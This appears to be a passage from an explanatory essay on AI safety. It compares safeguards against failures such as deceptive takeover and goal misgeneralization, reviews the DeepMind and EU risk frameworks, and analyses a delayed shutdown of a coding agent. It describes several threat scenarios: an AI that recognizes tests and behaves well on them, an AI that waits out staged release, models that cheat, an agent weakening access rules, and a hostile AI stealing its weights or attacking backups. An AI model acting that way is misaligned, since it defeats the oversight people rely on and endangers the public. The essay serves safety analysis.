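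That test shows whether a hostile model could get through. It would not have exposed the fault in a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company, because the fault involved no forbidden action or concealment. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that the tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts.

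### Six safeguards and six failures

The table gives a rough judgment of how much each safeguard helps against each failure. "Good" means the safeguard addresses the failure directly, "some" means it helps under particular conditions, and "little" means it mostly doesn't address the failure. An asterisk marks protection that depends largely on the system knowing that it is misbehaving.

| Failure | Better feedback | Testing in varied conditions | Monitoring | Limits on permissions | Staged release | Societal resilience |
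|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive takeover | Some* | Little | Some* | Good | Little | Some |
| Specification failure without a plan for power | Good | Some | Some* | Some | Some | Good |
| Goal misgeneralization | Little | Good | Some | Little | Some | Good |
| Breakdown or erratic behavior | Little | Good | Some | Good | Good | Good |
| People miss a warning or act too late | Little | Little | Little | Good | Some | Good |
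| Dependence on many working systems | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Good |

Better feedback corrects the cause of a specification failure. It does little about misgeneralized goals or breakdowns, which can occur even when designers score every training example correctly. It also can't make staff answer an alert, and it doesn't help when harm arises even though every system already does what its operator wants. It gives some protection against a takeover by making deception less rewarding in training. But once models exceed their overseers' knowledge, this protection depends on one copy of a model detecting another's deception and reporting it.

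Testing in varied conditions works best against misgeneralized goals and breakdowns, because both appear when conditions change. A simulated pandemic could have exposed the mask hoarding. Tests can also catch some specification failures, such as grid software that can't handle a heat wave and two failed power lines at once, if the testers think of that combination. Tests offer little protection against a deceptive system, which may recognize the test and behave well. Tests of one system also leave out the staff who must respond to it and the other systems it will compete with, though emergency drills and joint simulations could include them.

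How much monitoring helps depends on what people monitor. A program that searches a model's reasoning for signs of deceit can help against takeover and some kinds of cheating, since models such as o3 sometimes recognize that they are cheating. It would find nothing suspicious in the hospital system. Counting the masks on the wards would reveal the problem, whatever its cause. Similar checks on results catch many breakdowns, but too late if a single action does permanent damage. No monitor helps much when people ignore its alerts, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, or when every supermarket meets its targets but nobody counts the country's food reserves.

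Limits on permissions work whatever the system's motives. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that a system's tools make possible, then giving it only the permissions its task requires. An agent without permission to delete a live database can't delete it through malice or confusion, even if no one is watching. Such limits also protect well against takeover, as long as people keep them in place. They only partly contain specification failures, because bad code can arrive through a permitted channel. They do little in the hospital and supermarket cases, where the systems need permission to make the decisions that cause the harm.

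Staged release is most useful against random errors. If an agent makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Bad objectives and misgeneralized goals may not show up in a trial if the conditions that expose them are rare. For example, a pandemic could reach every hospital at once, long after the trial ended. Staged release also lets staff practice stepping in, but a patient, scheming AI would wait for full release. The supermarkets' switch to AI took nine years, so it was in effect a staged release.

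Societal resilience includes reserves, backup systems and people who can still do the work by hand. It limits the damage from most failures, even if no one has identified the cause. Hospitals can order masks themselves, grid operators can restore power, and human buyers can keep food deliveries going. Resilience gives less protection against a takeover, because a hostile system could attack the backups.

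A developer who focused on removing incentives to deceive, looking for deception and limiting permissions would be fairly well prepared for many failures, but largely unprotected against goal misgeneralization and gradual dependence. DeepMind's version of takeover preparation handles misgeneralization better because it also trains models on a wider range of inputs, though researchers looking for power-seeking might not think to include a mask shortage among those inputs.

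Safeguards against AI takeover can also make misuse worse, since a model that follows instructions better is more useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think this tradeoff is avoidable in principle, and recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance to reduce the risk. Governance matters partly because some mistakes that enable misuse happen outside AI companies. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how distributors and governments, as well as developers, could contribute to an attack.

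### How DeepMind, the EU and company frameworks divide the risks

DeepMind divides risks into four areas by who or what causes the harm, because this affects which safeguards work. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while mistakes involve no adversary. Structural risks arise from interactions among people, organizations and AI systems, and correcting any one person or system would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues note that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned AI could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

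Harm that the developer didn't intend counts as misalignment if the AI *knowingly* causes it, and as a mistake otherwise. For DeepMind, an AI "knows" if the reason for the harm exists somewhere in the model or its training, even if the model couldn't put it into words. The hospital system's learned preference for a full storeroom would therefore count as misalignment, although the system deceives nobody. By contrast, an AI that overloads a power line because no one told it the line needed maintenance has made a mistake.

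Under this definition, misalignment covers much more than the takeover scenario, but the same detector won't necessarily find every case. A detector that looks for lies would miss the storeroom preference. Overseers who could read everything a model had learned would find both the lies and the preference, but in 2025 Shah and colleagues considered research on reading models' internal workings too immature for this.

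The paper addresses two of four risk areas, misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes because ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and should work similarly for AI. It makes exceptions mainly for military systems and for AI that invents a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger. For AI mistakes in general, it recommends more capable AI, staged deployment, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, and "shields" that check each action before it takes effect.

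That reasoning holds only if operators apply the engineering. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than people can safeguard against the risks. Most of the resulting accidents would still fall well short of DeepMind's definition of severe harm, which requires significant harm to humanity. The exclusion is therefore more defensible in a paper about catastrophe than it would be in a hospital's safety plan.

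DeepMind leaves out structural risks because addressing them often requires new institutions, which an AI developer can't create alone. Better alignment could still help. For example, a government might require supermarkets' AI systems to preserve the country's ability to change course, but such a vague rule would be useful only if developers could train a system to follow it.

The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to consider a wider range of harms. Every provider must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation) and look for other risks of five types. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. Examples include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. Since a company must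 write scenarios for every risk it lists, a loss-of-control scenario alone would not be enough. The supermarket case could be listed as a threat to a critical sector, if the company thought of it. However, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, not to every business that builds a product on one, and a provider may know little about how ten supermarket chains use its model.

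Company frameworks tend to be narrower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, starts with the ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm. The company identifies the capabilities that would make this much easier and sets a threshold for each. It then tests models on safer substitute tasks, and adds security and restrictions on use when a model has the dangerous capability. The framework also covers capabilities that could help AI undermine human control. But a system that hoards masks to keep a storeroom full would not trigger the extra protection, because the task requires no dangerous capability.

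Published frameworks also leave gaps in control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combines public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other sources to describe a typical AI company. These documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail. They identify someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Companies may have assigned this authority without saying so publicly.

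### A stop command that arrives too late

The same researchers look for dangerous scenarios by starting with the people and systems meant to keep control. Their main method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, comes from safety engineering. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable and which conditions could lead to them. They map who controls what and what information each controller receives. Then they ask how each command could be unsafe, for example if a controller gives it at the wrong time or not at all.

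The researchers apply this to an imaginary company with an AI coding agent. The loss is that humans no longer control the company's code, and the hazardous condition is that the safeguards no longer match the agent's abilities or autonomy. The safety team's command to shut down one running copy of the agent becomes unsafe if it arrives after the agent has produced harmful output.

The researchers give two possible reasons for a delayed shutdown. The warning may reach the safety team late, or the team may recognize the danger but have to wait for approval. Suppose an agent begins weakening access rules at noon and makes one change a minute. The monitoring system takes 30 minutes to flag the problem, a delay the researchers question in their analysis of the public documents. The duty officer then needs 20 minutes to get a manager's approval. The shutdown command works as intended, but the agent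 has already made 50 changes.

Letting the duty officer act alone would reduce this to 30. To prevent the rest, the company would have to hold risky changes until the monitor had checked them. Both remedies work whether the agent is scheming or has misunderstood its instructions, and neither requires a better shutdown command.

Analysts can use a companion method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to examine how a company could lose control even if every safeguard worked as designed. Busy staff might grant a few more exceptions, remove alerts that had never caught anything, and review more code in the same time. Each decision could be reasonable, but together they would weaken every safeguard. Reviewers might also read the agent's explanation before its code, then check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

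These patterns can occur without a scheming agent. The method assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades the safeguards. Methods designed for accidents and exercises designed for takeover can each miss the other scenario. The researchers worked only from public documents, so they can't say how common these problems are, and they don't rank them.

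### Putting prices on imagined catastrophes

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for attaching numbers to scenarios. It divides catastrophes into three groups: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. A forecast based only on history gives no weight to the last two groups. The method aims to move events from the unimagined group to the imagined one before they happen.

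Their model for this is an exercise that the US government gives insurers. One version described a car bomb spreading radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and gave the date, time and wind direction. The attack was hypothetical, but the details let insurers work out which of their customers would be affected and estimate the losses.

In the AI version, an agency writes an equally specific story about a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do, and they update their estimates as real events occur. The agency combines the results, publishes them with the story, and then writes another. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers separate from the underwriters and studying several kinds of risk in parallel.

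At its simplest, the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss.

Suppose underwriters estimate that a hostile AI has a 0.01% chance per year of seizing an electricity grid, at a cost of $2 trillion, and that faulty AI-written code has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a blackout, at a cost of $100 billion. These invented figures imply expected losses of $200 million and $500 million a year. An analyst who considered only the hostile AI would miss more than two thirds of the total, even though the seizure would cost 20 times as much as the blackout.

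The stories should also include decisions that could have prevented the catastrophe. Underwriters could then compare safeguards by changing one decision and estimating the loss again. For example, manual controls at power stations might greatly reduce the cost of the blackout but do less against an AI that had planned for them.

The method has serious limits. Underwriters have no long record of AI catastrophes to calibrate their estimates against, and they could count the cost of an event twice if two stories describe it. Some losses are also hard to price, such as a permanent loss of human influence in a prosperous society. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't eliminate the deepest uncertainty, but argue that specific stories can reduce both complacency and overreaction.

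### Worst-case preparation and resilience

One reason to give takeover priority is that people may get only one chance to prevent it. For most technologies, DeepMind's researchers favor "observe and mitigate", which means releasing the technology gradually, watching for problems and fixing them. They reject this policy for severe harms, where the first failure could do too much damage. A society that learns from blackouts might therefore reasonably prepare for takeover in advance and deal with other failures as they appear. But waiting wouldn't work well for gradual dependence, which people may notice only when it has become hard to reverse.

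In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favor a broad range of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience the most neglected and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. Even a company that aligned its model perfectly wouldn't protect a hospital from someone else's model.

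RAND (2026) recommends resilience as the central goal of AI policy, defining it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. The idea appeared earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which argued that attempts to manage AI risk focused too much on what models can do and who can use them.

Resilience doesn't replace control over the AI systems themselves. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, whatever was wrong with the models' alignment. It adds that these methods won't remain sufficient without more research, better tools and changes in how AI companies operate.

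Much of the disagreement depends on how capable a hostile AI could become. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and argues that drastic measures to control such a system would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. If AI does turn out that way, backups and recovery plans should handle much of the danger. If MIRI's forecast is right, a hostile superintelligence would find ways around these safeguards, and they would help mainly against the weaker systems that came first.

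Some measures make sense under either forecast. A power station that can run without a network connection is harder for a hostile AI to seize and easier to restart after a software fault. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. Businesses may be no more willing. Some supermarket chains, for example, cut their food reserves to save money.
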